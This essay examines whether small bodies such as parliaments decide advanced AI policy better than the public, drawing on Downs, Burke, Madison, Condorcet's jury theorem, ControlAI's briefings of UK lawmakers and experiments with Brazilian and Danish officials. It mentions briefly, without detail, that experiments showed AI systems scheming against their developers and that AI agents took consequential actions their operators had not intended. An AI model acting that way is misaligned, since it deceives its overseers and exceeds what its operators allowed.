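# Small Representative Bodies as Decision-Makers on Advanced AI Policy

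## Why a small body might decide better, and why it might not

Advanced AI, which many writers call "frontier AI", usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day and those expected to follow them. Governments have to decide what the developers of these systems owe everyone else, including whether they must test a system before release, who pays when one does harm, and whether some systems should exist at all. The whole public can decide such questions directly in a referendum, but far more often a small body decides them. A small body is a group of a few to several hundred people, elected or appointed, that decides for a larger public, such as a parliament, a committee of seven, or a company's board.

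Three claims recur in the argument over which arrangement suits AI better. The first is that a small body is easier to educate, since a few hundred people can sit through briefings that tens of millions never will. The second is that a small body is easier to capture, which means getting it to consistently serve a special interest instead of the public, whether through lobbying, bribery or persuasion. The third is that a small body makes better decisions than the public would. All three claims are much older than AI, and most of the theory behind them dates from the eighteenth century or the 1950s.

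### Why few voters study the question

The case for leaving a technical subject to a few people starts with how little incentive most voters have to study it. Economists use the term "rational ignorance" for a voter's choice not to study an issue because one vote almost never changes the result. Suppose a good AI law would be worth $10,000 to a voter over her lifetime, and her vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding a referendum on it. Even if studying the question took her from a blind guess to certainty, it would be worth at most a tenth of a cent to her, which is less than the value of the evening she would spend reading.

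The American economist Anthony Downs made this argument in his 1957 book *An Economic Theory of Democracy*. In a passage that DBx (2017) quotes on the blog Cafe Hayek, Downs added that a voter gains nothing by being better or worse informed than everyone else. If other voters are well informed, she benefits from that however little she knows, and if they are badly informed, she can't produce those benefits alone. Each voter therefore doesn't put in the effort to become informed. Econlib's *Public Choice* reports that economists who study politics generally accept this conclusion, which doesn't depend on voters being stupid or lazy.

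In a legislature of 101 members, if each of the other 100 is as likely to vote yes as no, the last member has about an 8% chance of breaking a tie. Party discipline usually makes the real chance much smaller, but it is still far higher than one in ten million. Legislators also have a salary and staff that help them study the issues.

*An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (Downs, 1957) gives reason to doubt how far this goes. In its model, parties draw up policies only to win votes, and everyone does only what is worth the resources it takes. A politician would therefore study AI only if knowing about it helped win elections. Members also have hundreds of other subjects to study, so they too can be rationally ignorant, though less so than voters.

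Downs also argued that when information takes time or money to acquire, people who want a particular outcome will supply it. They need not lie, because they can supply only the facts that favour their side. Anyone who can afford to inform undecided voters therefore has more influence than a single vote would give them. Some of these persuaders work to create a public opinion, then present themselves to the government as the voice of the electorate. Downs thought a governing party also becomes open to bribery, because it needs money to persuade voters itself. The difficulty of acquiring information is thus a reason to hand decisions to specialists, but it also gives outsiders a way to influence them.

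### Judgement or instructions

Educating representatives achieves little if they aren't allowed to act on what they learn. Edmund Burke addressed this problem in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* on 3 November 1774, just after they had elected him to Parliament. His colleague had told the voters that a member's will ought to be subservient to theirs. Burke agreed that constituents' wishes should carry great weight and that a member should put their interests before his own. But he refused to give up his judgement, and told the voters that a representative "betrays, instead of serving" them if he sacrifices it to their opinion.

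Burke's argument was partly about procedure. He said that legislation is a matter of reason, and that it makes no sense for one set of men to deliberate while another decides, perhaps three hundred miles from those who heard the arguments. Political theorists now call Burke's kind of member a trustee, who decides by their own judgement, and his colleague's kind a delegate, who votes as constituents wish.

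Whether representatives act as delegates or trustees matters a good deal for a subject like AI, because they may learn from a briefing that their constituents have misunderstood the technology. A delegate must still vote as constituents want or go home and persuade them, while a trustee can act on the new information at once. But the trustee model gives less protection against capture, because anyone who wants to mislead a trustee has to convince only the trustee, whereas a delegate's vote changes only when the voters' opinion does.

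Elections limit how far representatives can follow their own judgement. According to an editor's note to Burke's speech, he acted on his principle, took positions that Bristol disliked, saw that he could not win there in 1780 and withdrew from the poll. He stayed in Parliament because his patron, Lord Rockingham, gave him a safe seat. His independence from voters therefore depended on one nobleman, which need not have affected his judgement but did leave him under an obligation.

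Burke also assumed that Parliament serves one nation with one interest. James Madison, defending the proposed US Constitution in *The Federalist 10* (November 1787), did not think legislators were so detached. He called them "advocates and parties to the causes which they determine", as when creditors vote on the law of debt or manufacturers vote on tariffs.

### How many members

Madison worried about faction, meaning a majority or minority united by a passion or interest opposed to the rights of others or the lasting good of the community. He hoped a chosen few would "refine and enlarge" public opinion, and that these representatives might voice the public good better than the people would if they met in person. But he acknowledged that the reverse could happen, since men of "sinister designs" might win election by intrigue or corruption and then betray the voters.

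Size was part of his remedy. However small the republic, Madison wrote, it needs enough representatives to guard against "the cabals of a few", and however large, it must keep them few enough to avoid "the confusion of a multitude". He had a reason for thinking that numbers frustrate plots: people with a dishonourable purpose distrust one another, and the distrust grows with the number whose agreement they need. (The arithmetic of buying votes follows the same line.)

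Three months later Publius put numbers on the idea in *The Federalist 55*. Publius was a shared pen name, and historians usually credit this essay to Madison. He argued that sixty or seventy men deserve more trust with a given power than six or seven, but that six or seven hundred would not be proportionally better, and that at six or seven thousand the reasoning reverses. A body that is too small loses the benefit of free discussion and its members can too easily combine for improper ends, while passion takes over in one that is too large. He offered no formula, and said that few political problems are less open to a precise solution.

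Publius was defending a House of Representatives that would open with 65 members, against critics who thought 65 too few to be safe. He answered the fear of foreign bribery by pointing out that the Congress that ran the Revolutionary War was smaller, met in secret and did not answer directly to the people, yet the enemy had not bought it despite having every motive to. That is one case, told by an advocate, and the absence of rumours about a secret body is weak evidence of its honesty. His better argument was that the House would be checked by elections every two years, state legislatures with reasons to watch it, and a ban on members taking offices created or made more lucrative during their term.

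Madison argued in *The Federalist 58*, of February 1788, that the more members an assembly has, the fewer actually direct it. A larger body has a greater share of members with little information, and they are the most easily swayed by a skilled speaker. The government may look more democratic while becoming "more oligarchic" in spirit. If he was right, the number of seats is a poor measure of how hard a body is to capture. In a chamber of 600 where five people understand the bill and the rest follow them, a lobbyist needs to persuade only about five people.

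### Condorcet's arithmetic

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, stated part of the problem precisely in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes his result for a group that chooses by majority between two options, one of which is correct. The result assumes that each member has the same probability of choosing correctly, that this probability is greater than one half, and that the members' errors are independent, so learning that one member erred gives no information about whether the others did. Under these assumptions, the chance of a correct majority rises as the (odd) number of members grows, and it approaches certainty.

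Take *p* = 0.6 and three members. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432. Together that makes 0.648, so the trio already does better than any of its members. For a body of *n* the general formula is

$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

which gives about 75% for 11 members and about 98% for 101. The calculation is just as ruthless in the other direction. At *p* = 0.45, where each member does slightly worse than a coin, a majority of 11 is right about 37% of the time and a majority of 101 about 16%.

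If voters are each right more often than not and their errors are independent, majority voting favors the public over a small body. A million such voters, each right 51% of the time, would almost always be right as a group. Education can give a small body an advantage over a somewhat larger group. Eleven members who are each right 70% of the time reach the right majority decision 92% of the time, against 84% for 101 members who are each right 55% of the time. But 1,001 people at that same 55% reach about 99.9%. Anyone who prefers the small body for its accuracy therefore has to believe either that the public does worse than chance on this question or that its errors are far from independent.

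Rational ignorance partly supports the first belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Condorcet's *p* may itself depend on the size of the group, because members of a very large body feel less responsible and put in less effort, and because deliberation stops working when too many take part. Accuracy might then rise with size up to some point and fall beyond it, which is close to what Madison thought. But ignorance alone only moves a voter's chance of being right towards one half, and it would take something misleading to push that chance lower.

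### When everyone hears the same briefing

Independence is the less plausible of Condorcet's two assumptions. Secret ballots do not guarantee it, since people who never speak to each other may still have read the same report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such influences common causes and observes that voters usually have many of them, such as shared evidence, concepts and habits of reasoning. Common causes lead to correlated errors, which are mistakes that members share because they rely on the same source. Adding members does not cancel these errors.

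Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved that when all jurors rely on the same evidence, the chance of a correct majority approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading as the jury grows. That chance is typically below 1, so adding jurors cannot correct an error caused by, for example, a doctored document they all trust.

Suppose a legislature receives one expert briefing on an AI bill, and the briefing's conclusion is right 80% of the time. Members judging alone are right 60% of the time, independently of one another. Each member either adopts that conclusion or relies on their own judgement.

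| Chance that a member follows the briefing | Accuracy of one member | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 75% | 98% |
| One in four | 65% | 81% | 83% |
| One in two | 70% | 81% | 80% |
| Certain | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Individual members are better informed with each step down the table, but the committee of 11 improves only a little and the chamber of 101 gets worse, falling from 98% to 80%. This is because whenever the briefing is wrong, the members who follow it are all wrong together, and the rest can no longer outvote them. With these figures, once more than one member in six follows the briefing, a very large body will nearly always decide wrongly when the briefing is wrong.

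The main complication in the claim that small bodies are easier to educate is that education can destroy the independence of members' judgements while making each member more accurate. Whether the body decides better overall depends on how its members are educated. If three briefers whose errors are independent each teach a third of the members, and every member believes their own briefer, the body is right about 90% of the time, compared with 80% if a single briefer teaches everyone. Discussion among members can also help or hurt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that deliberation usually improves judgement, because people come to draw on more sources than they started with, but that it sometimes spreads misleading evidence or starts a cascade in which people follow a bad opinion leader.

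The 98% in the table's top row is too high for real legislators, though, because they do not start out independent. They share party lines and newspapers. If they had all been following a common source that was right 60% of the time, a briefing that was right 80% of the time would only improve their accuracy. The near-perfect figure for a million voters is too high for the same reason, since they also get their news from a limited number of places. The accuracy of a body of any size depends on how many separate lines of evidence reach it.

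It also matters who writes the briefing. Downs's persuader carefully selects true facts, which makes the briefing less likely to support the right decision. A body that follows it will serve the persuader's interest even if every member is honest, and to the members this kind of capture will look the same as education.

### Why AI is a hard subject

Advanced AI complicates each part of this picture. The technology changes faster than legislatures usually work, so a member who studied it carefully last year may hold confident views that are out of date. Experts disagree about whether developers will soon build superintelligence (AI that would exceed the best humans at most or all intellectual tasks), how dangerous it would be, and which rules would help, so a member cannot defer to them without first choosing among them. The companies that a law would regulate hold much of the detailed knowledge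 of how the newest systems behave. Legislators who want the best-informed briefing may therefore have to get it from an interested party, because independent sources may know less.

Other regulated industries, such as pharmaceuticals and banking, share that last feature. With AI, the evidence may also be too thin to settle the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that all the evidence available at the time of a decision can still leave the right answer open, so a group of any size can be wrong however well it reasons.

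### What a better decision could mean

Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that a question has a correct answer before anyone votes. Some AI questions have one, at least in principle, such as whether a given test detects a dangerous capability. Others depend on values, such as how much risk is worth accepting for faster medical research. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that in politics, an ambiguous question is often more of a problem than the lack of a correct answer. Voters in a presidential election, for example, may be judging which candidate would best promote the public good or which would best satisfy citizens' preferences, and those can be different candidates.

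Any claim that one body decided better than another about AI is ambiguous in the same way. "Better" may refer to technical soundness, meaning that the rule rests on a correct account of the systems and would do what its drafters intend. Condorcet's arithmetic addresses this standard. It may instead refer to how well the decision matches what people would want after learning about the subject, which can differ from what they tell a pollster today. Timeliness is a separate standard and can conflict with soundness, since a legislature that spends three years perfecting a rule may produce an excellent law for systems that are no longer in use. Freedom from capture concerns how the body reached its decision. A captured committee can still pass a sound law if its patron's interest coincides with the public's, and an honest committee can make serious mistakes.

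These standards call for different evidence. The soundness of a law usually becomes clear only after it has been in force for some time, and discovering informed preferences takes a survey or a deliberative exercise. Dates are easy to check. Capture tends to leave indirect traces, such as money, meetings, and amendments that match a lobbyist's draft. A member's vote is weak evidence, because someone who backs or opposes strict rules on AI may have learned a great deal or may have heard from only one campaign.

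## Briefing British lawmakers one by one: the ControlAI campaign

ControlAI is a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence because it believes this technology could cause human extinction. Since late 2024, its staff have asked British lawmakers for meetings, explained this risk to them, and invited them to sign a public statement. The campaign's records show roughly how much work it takes to educate a small body about advanced AI, though almost all the figures come from ControlAI or people close to it.

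García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, described the first months of the British work, which she leads. She started with parliamentarians who had shown an interest in AI, but this was slow, so she began writing to members she had no connection to. She sent repeated reminders, and more of them agreed to meet than she had expected. By mid-May 2025 she had briefed over 70 lawmakers. A little over a third were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

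By her estimate, 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. Legislators have more reason than voters to study AI, but most of these legislators had not done so. Many said they wanted to learn more but had no time. MPs typically have three to five staff, who work mainly on constituents' problems, and some peers have none.

### What members heard

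Briefings lasted about 45 minutes, and two ControlAI staff usually attended, in person or on a call. García Martínez advises against opening with the bare claim that AI could cause extinction, because the member will ask how, and a stranger then has to prove it. She opened instead with a 2023 statement in which AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies said reducing that risk should be a global priority. She gave members the list of signatories and explained who some of them were, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak about the dangers.

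Then she explained why such people worry. Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but they train an AI system on large amounts of data and can learn little about how the finished system works by looking inside it. ControlAI summarizes this by saying that AI is "grown, not built". She often added an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that researchers understand perhaps 3% of how these systems work. She also described experiments in which AI systems schemed against their developers, and pointed out that regulators already make the builders of bridges, medicines and aircraft prove their products safe. To show that voters cared, she cited a YouGov poll, commissioned with ControlAI, in which 87% of respondents wanted developers to prove that AI systems are safe before releasing them.

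She chose memorable lines because members who support a campaign need to remember its arguments to defend it to colleagues and constituents. She kept about 80% of the pitch the same from one meeting to the next and used the rest to try out new examples.

The briefing ended with a request to sign three short paragraphs. The first repeats the 2023 warning. The second praises specialised AI for its benefits to science, medicine and public services, but claims that superintelligent systems would endanger national and global security. The third calls on the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems, but doesn't mention a ban. Even so, the staffers and MPs who saw an early version told ControlAI that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction".

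### How the signatures grew

By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez had met had signed. Her paper *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that by February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 directly to parliamentarians and 14 to their staff alone. MPs made up 42% of the sample, peers 35% and devolved members 22%.

She found the first ten supporters the hardest to win, because signing seemed riskier when few others had done it. From ten to about 40 or 50, support rose steadily with the number of briefings. After that, supporters introduced her to colleagues, more constituents wrote to their MPs, and each new signature took less effort.

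The number of lawmakers backing the campaign passed 100 in the week of 11 December 2025, according to a ControlAI post repeated in California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. It reached 125 by 5 May 2026, with 93 at Westminster and 32 in devolved legislatures, according to an evaluation of the campaign by lgonza and a co-author. They published it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing which charitable projects do the most good. On 30 July, Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, still gave the total as "more than 125".

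These totals only partly match García Martínez's remark in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster". ControlAI had about 23 supporters in mid-May 2025, a third of 70 lawmakers. It then gained about 77 in seven months, or 11 a month, which looks like the acceleration she describes. But it gained only about five a month from December to May, and perhaps hardly any in the following three months. ControlAI may have been running out of easily persuaded members, or its staff may have been spending less time on signatures, since she writes that her conversations had moved on to the case for a prohibition.

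### Staff time and money

About three of ControlAI's employees worked on the UK Parliament, according to lgonza, and in sixteen months they held more than 160 meetings. That is about 1,000 working days, or a little over six per meeting. Some of the meetings were follow-ups or involved only staff. García Martínez counted 126 members briefed in about 150 meetings. At that ratio, each lawmaker would have taken seven or eight working days, nearly all of it outside the 45-minute conversation.

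ControlAI's published accounts of the campaign don't include a cost per briefing. Assuming each adviser cost £75,000 a year including overheads, the work would have cost about £300,000, or £2,200 per lawmaker briefed. Counting all of ControlAI's 9 to 15 employees would make the cost three to five times as high, but many of them were working on publicity or on other countries.

The UK has about 1,700 lawmakers, including those in the devolved legislatures. Briefing them all at this rate would take about 50 years of staff time. Ten advisers could do this in one five-year Parliament if every lawmaker agreed to meet. Briefing the roughly 48 million registered voters at the same rate would take 1.4 million years of staff time.

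No campaign would approach voters that way, so a fairer comparison uses the methods campaigns do use on the public. Greenpeace's Project Climate Vote, one of the campaigns in lgonza's evaluation, trained 2,500 volunteers, knocked on 50,000 doors and collected 223,737 pledges from voters in about a year. That is roughly one voter in 200, and a doorstep pledge involves much less explanation than a 45-minute briefing. Online video is cheaper still. Andrea (2026), a post by ControlAI's founder Andrea Miotti, reports 14 videos made with creators who have more than 20 million subscribers between them. Viewers could not ask questions, and nobody measured what they learned.

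ControlAI also tried to reach lawmakers through voters. Its British subscribers sent politicians over 10,000 emails, which lgonza credits with between five and ten signatures. That is at least a thousand emails per signature, compared with about two meetings per signature. Anyone with a few paid staff can do much better by talking to lawmakers directly.

The AI industry can do the same, and has far more staff. Using official disclosures from the last quarter of 2024 through the last quarter of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, industry had nearly nine meetings for every one held by anyone else. The comparison is uneven, because ControlAI mostly approached backbenchers, whose meetings aren't disclosed, and hearing from companies is part of a minister's job. But it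 shows that any interested party can take advantage of how little effort it takes to educate a small body.

### Eight other campaigns

lgonza's evaluation compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns to judge whether 125 signatures was a good result. Six of them recruited parliamentarians. The monthly averages below come from dividing the evaluation's figures.

| Campaign | Aim | Lawmakers recruited | Time taken | Average per month |
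|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | A binding climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 9.8 |
| ControlAI | Regulation of the most powerful AI | 125 | 16 months | 7.8 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | 7.3 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature law | 246 | 5.5 years | 3.7 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Opposition to net zero policies | About 50 | 3 years | 1.4 |
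| Results UK | Membership of its parliamentary groups | 375 or more | 40 years | 0.8 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Support for environmental principles | 130 or more at its peak | 15 years | 0.7 |

The other two recruited outside Parliament. One was Greenpeace's voter drive, and the other was a pledge on Palestine that 1,152 local councillors signed in two months.

The evaluation concludes that ControlAI ran one of the fastest and most resource-efficient campaigns in recent British politics. The People's Pledge signed up 87 MPs in a year, while ControlAI took longer to gain 93 Westminster supporters, only about half of them MPs. The conclusion therefore depends on allowing for what each campaign started with. The People's Pledge had a wealthy chairman, a sympathetic press and a public that already favoured a referendum, while ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament and a subject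 that few members had heard of. That adjustment is reasonable, but its size is a matter of judgement, as is the evaluation's rating of ControlAI's statement as a "high" commitment.

The evaluators had reasons to be generous. They belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI commented on their draft. They disclosed all this and invited criticism. They also recommended more funding for ControlAI as one of the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. The number of signatures can't by itself support that conclusion, which also depends on how much a signature changes policy and how much a policy reduces the risk. The Big Ask is the better example of changing policy, because its climate bill was in the government's programme within 18 months and became law in 2008.

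Legislatures lose members who have already been briefed, and the staff-time figures leave out the work of briefing their replacements. The Conservative Environment Network's caucus, for example, fell from over 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election.

### Does signing show understanding?

García Martínez calls a public stance a "tangible, verifiable signal" that a member understands the issue, cares about it and wants others to know. She gives little weight to compliments because politicians are polite and seldom tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time. Signing a warning about human extinction could embarrass a politician, and she thinks members will avoid speaking publicly about something they can't explain. The signatories' names are public, so outsiders can check that part of her evidence.

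This argument is stronger for the early supporters, who signed when almost nobody else had, than for the later ones. The share of lawmakers who signed after a meeting rose from one in three in May 2025 to 48.5% a year later. The second figure leaves out people who already supported the campaign, so the two may not be strictly comparable. But García Martínez attributes the easier recruitment to members seeing trusted colleagues take part. Those members took a smaller risk and may have relied on their colleagues' judgement instead of their own.

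Some members signed by email without a meeting, or signed when they met the staff, before the briefing had begun. If 48.5% of about 160 meetings produced a signature, those meetings account for fewer than 80 of the 125 signatures, so a third or more may have come in other ways. These members had not learned about the subject from a ControlAI briefing when they signed, but they may still have understood it well. Viscount Camrose, whom ControlAI lists as a supporter, is a former minister for AI.

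The wording also allows for other motives. The first paragraph only reports what experts have said, so a member can accept it without having a view on whether the experts are right. The last paragraph asks the government to keep a promise, and an opposition politician might be happy to sign such a request on any subject.

The signing rate also cannot be generalized to the members ControlAI has not met. By February 2026 it had briefed about 7% of the country's lawmakers, and those who agree to hear a stranger talk about extinction are probably more receptive than average. Nobody tested what members knew before and after the briefings, or gave a comparison group a different briefing, as researchers have done in controlled studies of politicians.

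Members' public statements are better evidence than their signatures. On 29 January 2026 the House of Lords debated an international moratorium on superintelligence. Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes the official record, has the full exchange. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who called the debate, thanked ControlAI for its support. Lord Clement-Jones, a signatory, argued in his own terms that regulating only the uses of AI would fail once a system could outwit its regulators, and compared a ban with the treaty that protects the ozone layer. He also told the House that AI systems are "grown" and that researchers understand only 3% of how they work. Both claims are among ControlAI's talking points, but he had co-chaired a parliamentary group on AI for nine years and could easily have picked them up elsewhere.

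Speeches like his suggest that some supporters can restate the case well. They don't show whether the case is right, and a hundred members who heard the same pitch could share the same mistake. But several MPs told García Martínez that technology companies often lobbied them about the benefits of AI, and that hearing about the risks was a change. Although the briefing was one-sided, it may have given those members a second perspective.

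### Members and experts who disagreed

Ten members spoke in the January debate before the minister replied. Five wanted to halt or prohibit the development of superintelligence. A sixth, Baroness Neville-Jones, thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because the United States would not regulate AI while Donald Trump was president.

The other four disagreed with the proposal, though most accepted that there was a danger. Lord Tarassenko, an engineering professor, thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. He preferred a commission on the ethics of superintelligence and a consultation on requiring companies to submit their models for safety testing. Lord Markham argued that superintelligence would be easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme, so a one-sided halt would leave its development to North Korea or terrorists. Lord Patel feared losing medical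 and scientific advances. Lord Stevenson of Balmacara wanted better regulation and opposed any attempt to suppress the research.

Tarassenko also reported a more basic objection from Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher. LeCun believes that language is a small part of intelligence, that superintelligence is a long way off, and that nobody will build it from language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. If he is right, Parliament would be legislating against a remote possibility. Tarassenko described this as a minority position and placed Hinton at the other extreme, with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind in between. His four-minute remarks to the Lords covered a wider range of expert opinion than ControlAI's opening list of signatories.

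In the briefings, some parliamentarians suspected that technology executives exaggerate the danger to attract investors. García Martínez would answer that Hinton and others had no such interest, and that some employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out. One staffer thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes. Events have weakened that view. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament, AI minister Narayan (2026) described several cases that summer in which AI agents took consequential actions that their operators had not intended. Such incidents make a loss of control easier to imagine, but they don't show when superintelligence might arrive or whether people could control it.

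Members who want a less partisan introduction can now read *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), an impartial briefing that the House of Commons Library published in October. It describes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

### From signatures to a bill

At the end of the January debate, the minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, defended the existing approach, in which each sector's regulators deal with AI where people use it. She declined to speculate about new legislation.

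ControlAI's supporters then began to propose laws themselves. On 18 March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs tabled NC12, an amendment to a government cyber security bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and ControlAI supporter, had drafted it with ControlAI's help, and eleven MPs co-sponsored it. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as one that threatened large-scale harm to human life or serious damage to national security. Sobel was still promoting the idea that summer in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, where he encouraged the Lords to take it up in the autumn. The bill was still "upcoming" in early December, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

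On 8 September Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which goes much further than the statement that 125 lawmakers had signed. *UK ASI Draft Bill* explains that ControlAI wrote the draft with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. The bill would ban AI systems that could seriously damage national security because they can displace or get around the human authorities responsible for it. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* adds that it would restrict precursors to such systems, create criminal offences punishable by large fines or prison, and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban.

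Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a few minutes to argue for a new law. Bills from individual members very rarely pass without government support, and the government refused to support this one, calling the ban the wrong approach. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers were exploring narrower measures against national security risks.

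Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to change his mind. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). This list is more informative than the earlier one because its signatories endorsed a specific bill that the government opposed. The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, normally the first full debate on its principles, for 13 November.

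On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, at which AI systems might improve themselves without human direction. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* set out his response: a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The agreement would rest on four principles, covering human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit, none of which prohibits building superintelligence.

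Burnham had moved towards ControlAI's description of the danger without adopting its remedy, and the briefings may not have been the reason. He cited a letter from the government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. The institute wrote that AI could outpace people's ability to control it, but stressed that this was highly uncertain. He also pointed to evidence that AI had assisted a recent attack on the work and pensions ministry. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes him calling it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as an issue since he took office in July. By then ControlAI had collected almost all of its known signatures, and it had briefed the prime minister's office at least five months earlier, under his predecessor.

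## Experiments on whether politicians learn from evidence

ControlAI had no comparison group for the lawmakers it briefed, so some of those who signed its statement might have backed regulation anyway. Researchers can deal with this problem by randomly choosing who receives information. If the groups with and without the information are large enough, they will be alike on average in other important ways, so the information probably explains any later difference in their beliefs or decisions.

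The largest of these experiments took place in Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) reached officials from 2,150 local governments through the National Confederation of Municipalities, a nonpartisan association of most of the country's municipalities. Brazilian mayors are directly elected and can change many local policies without waiting for a legislature.

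### What officials would pay for a research result

The first experiment tested whether officials wanted research findings and believed them. It involved 764 people at the association's conferences in 2017 and 2018. About half were mayors, and most of the rest were local legislators or heads of municipal departments. The research was about early childhood programmes, which aim to improve young children's cognitive skills.

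Each official, working alone on a tablet, first guessed how much such a programme would raise children's scores in their own municipality. The average guess was 0.42 standard deviations, about twice what a Brazilian student gains from an extra year of high school. The researchers then offered the result of one of four real studies and disclosed its location and sample size. Two studies were small (130 participants in Jamaica and 123 in Michigan), and two were large (1,420 in Colombia and 4,667 across the United States).

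Each official received 100 tickets in a lottery for a free trip to the United States and named the most they would give up to see the result. The tablet then drew a number at random. If it was within their limit, they gave up that many tickets and saw the result. Naming a false limit gained them nothing, because the limit did not affect the number drawn.

Officials offered 45 tickets on average, worth about $36 based on how many tickets they would trade for gift cards. Almost all of them offered something, and they offered about 9% more for the large studies. These figures don't show that a mayor would spend public money or free time on research, and some officials may have offered more to please the researchers.

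The price was usually zero, so 80–90% of officials saw the result no matter how little they had offered. That let the researchers measure learning among the uninterested as well as the curious. After seeing the result, each official gave a new estimate for their municipality. Hjort and colleagues compared these answers with a standard model of learning:

$$\text{new estimate}=(1-\pi)\times\text{old estimate}+\pi\times\text{study result},\qquad \pi=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{old}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{old}}+\sigma^2_{\text{study}}}$$

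σ² measures how uncertain the official is about each number. An official who is unsure of their own guess but trusts the study has a π close to 1. On average π was about one third, so an official who guessed 0.42 and then read a study reporting 0.20 would typically move to about 0.35.

Officials gave large studies more weight than small ones, but the difference was probably too small. The Colombian study had 11 times as many participants as the Jamaican one. Under the paper's simplifying assumptions, π/(1−π) should also have been 11 times as high for the Colombian study, but it was only 1.8 times as high.

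Officials' responses varied a lot around these averages. About 28% didn't change their estimate at all, 15% moved away from the study's result, and 13% moved past it. Some of this is due to rounding, because the tablet accepted answers only in steps of 0.1. The researchers looked for signs that officials resisted results that contradicted their earlier beliefs, and found none.

### Whether a 45-minute session changed policy

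The second experiment tested whether information changed mayors' decisions. In late 2016, 1,818 mayors from towns of 5,000 to 100,000 people attended a convention for newly elected mayors. The researchers randomly invited 881 of them to a session on raising local tax revenue and left the other 937 as a control group. Of those invited, 38% came. A local instructor spent 30 minutes describing letters that remind people to pay their taxes and trials that had measured the letters' effect. The main estimate was a 12% increase in tax compliance. She then took questions for 15 minutes and gave the mayors a printed summary. The session was about as long as a ControlAI briefing.

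Between 15 and 24 months later, surveyors who did not know which mayors had received invitations telephoned the municipalities. They reached at least one official in 81% of them. In the control group, 31.7% of respondents said their municipality used tax reminders. Attending the session raised that share by an estimated 10.3 percentage points (standard error 5.3, 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21), so the true effect could be negligible or twice as large. The estimate was almost the same when based on the answers of tax officials, who had less reason than mayors to flatter the researchers.

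Most of the invited mayors did not attend, so inviting 100 of them led to only about four extra adoptions. That is still a good result for a 45-minute talk about an inexpensive policy.

Hjort and colleagues could not establish why the session worked. Some mayors may simply have learned that reminder letters existed, and a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well. But the session had no detectable effect on the use of financial incentives for taxpayers, so it probably did more than draw attention to taxes. More than a year later, estimates of the letters' effect were also about 20% closer to the 12% figure, even among tax officials who had not attended. The researchers couldn't observe whether these municipalities collected more tax, so the claim that their policy improved rests on the earlier trials elsewhere.

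Downs's theory predicts that politicians will study a subject only if it helps them win elections, so mayors who could not run again should have shown less interest. They were just as likely to attend as other mayors, and the researchers found no clear difference in how many adopted the letters. This is weak evidence against Downs because only about 16% of the mayors were in their final term.

### When the evidence touches a political belief

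Danish politicians did much worse on a subject that divided them. Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, surveyed 954 city councillors, 39% of Denmark's total, and later gave the same questions to 1,006 citizens. The questions were about the long-running dispute over whether public bodies or private companies should provide public services, and respondents were first asked where they stood on it.

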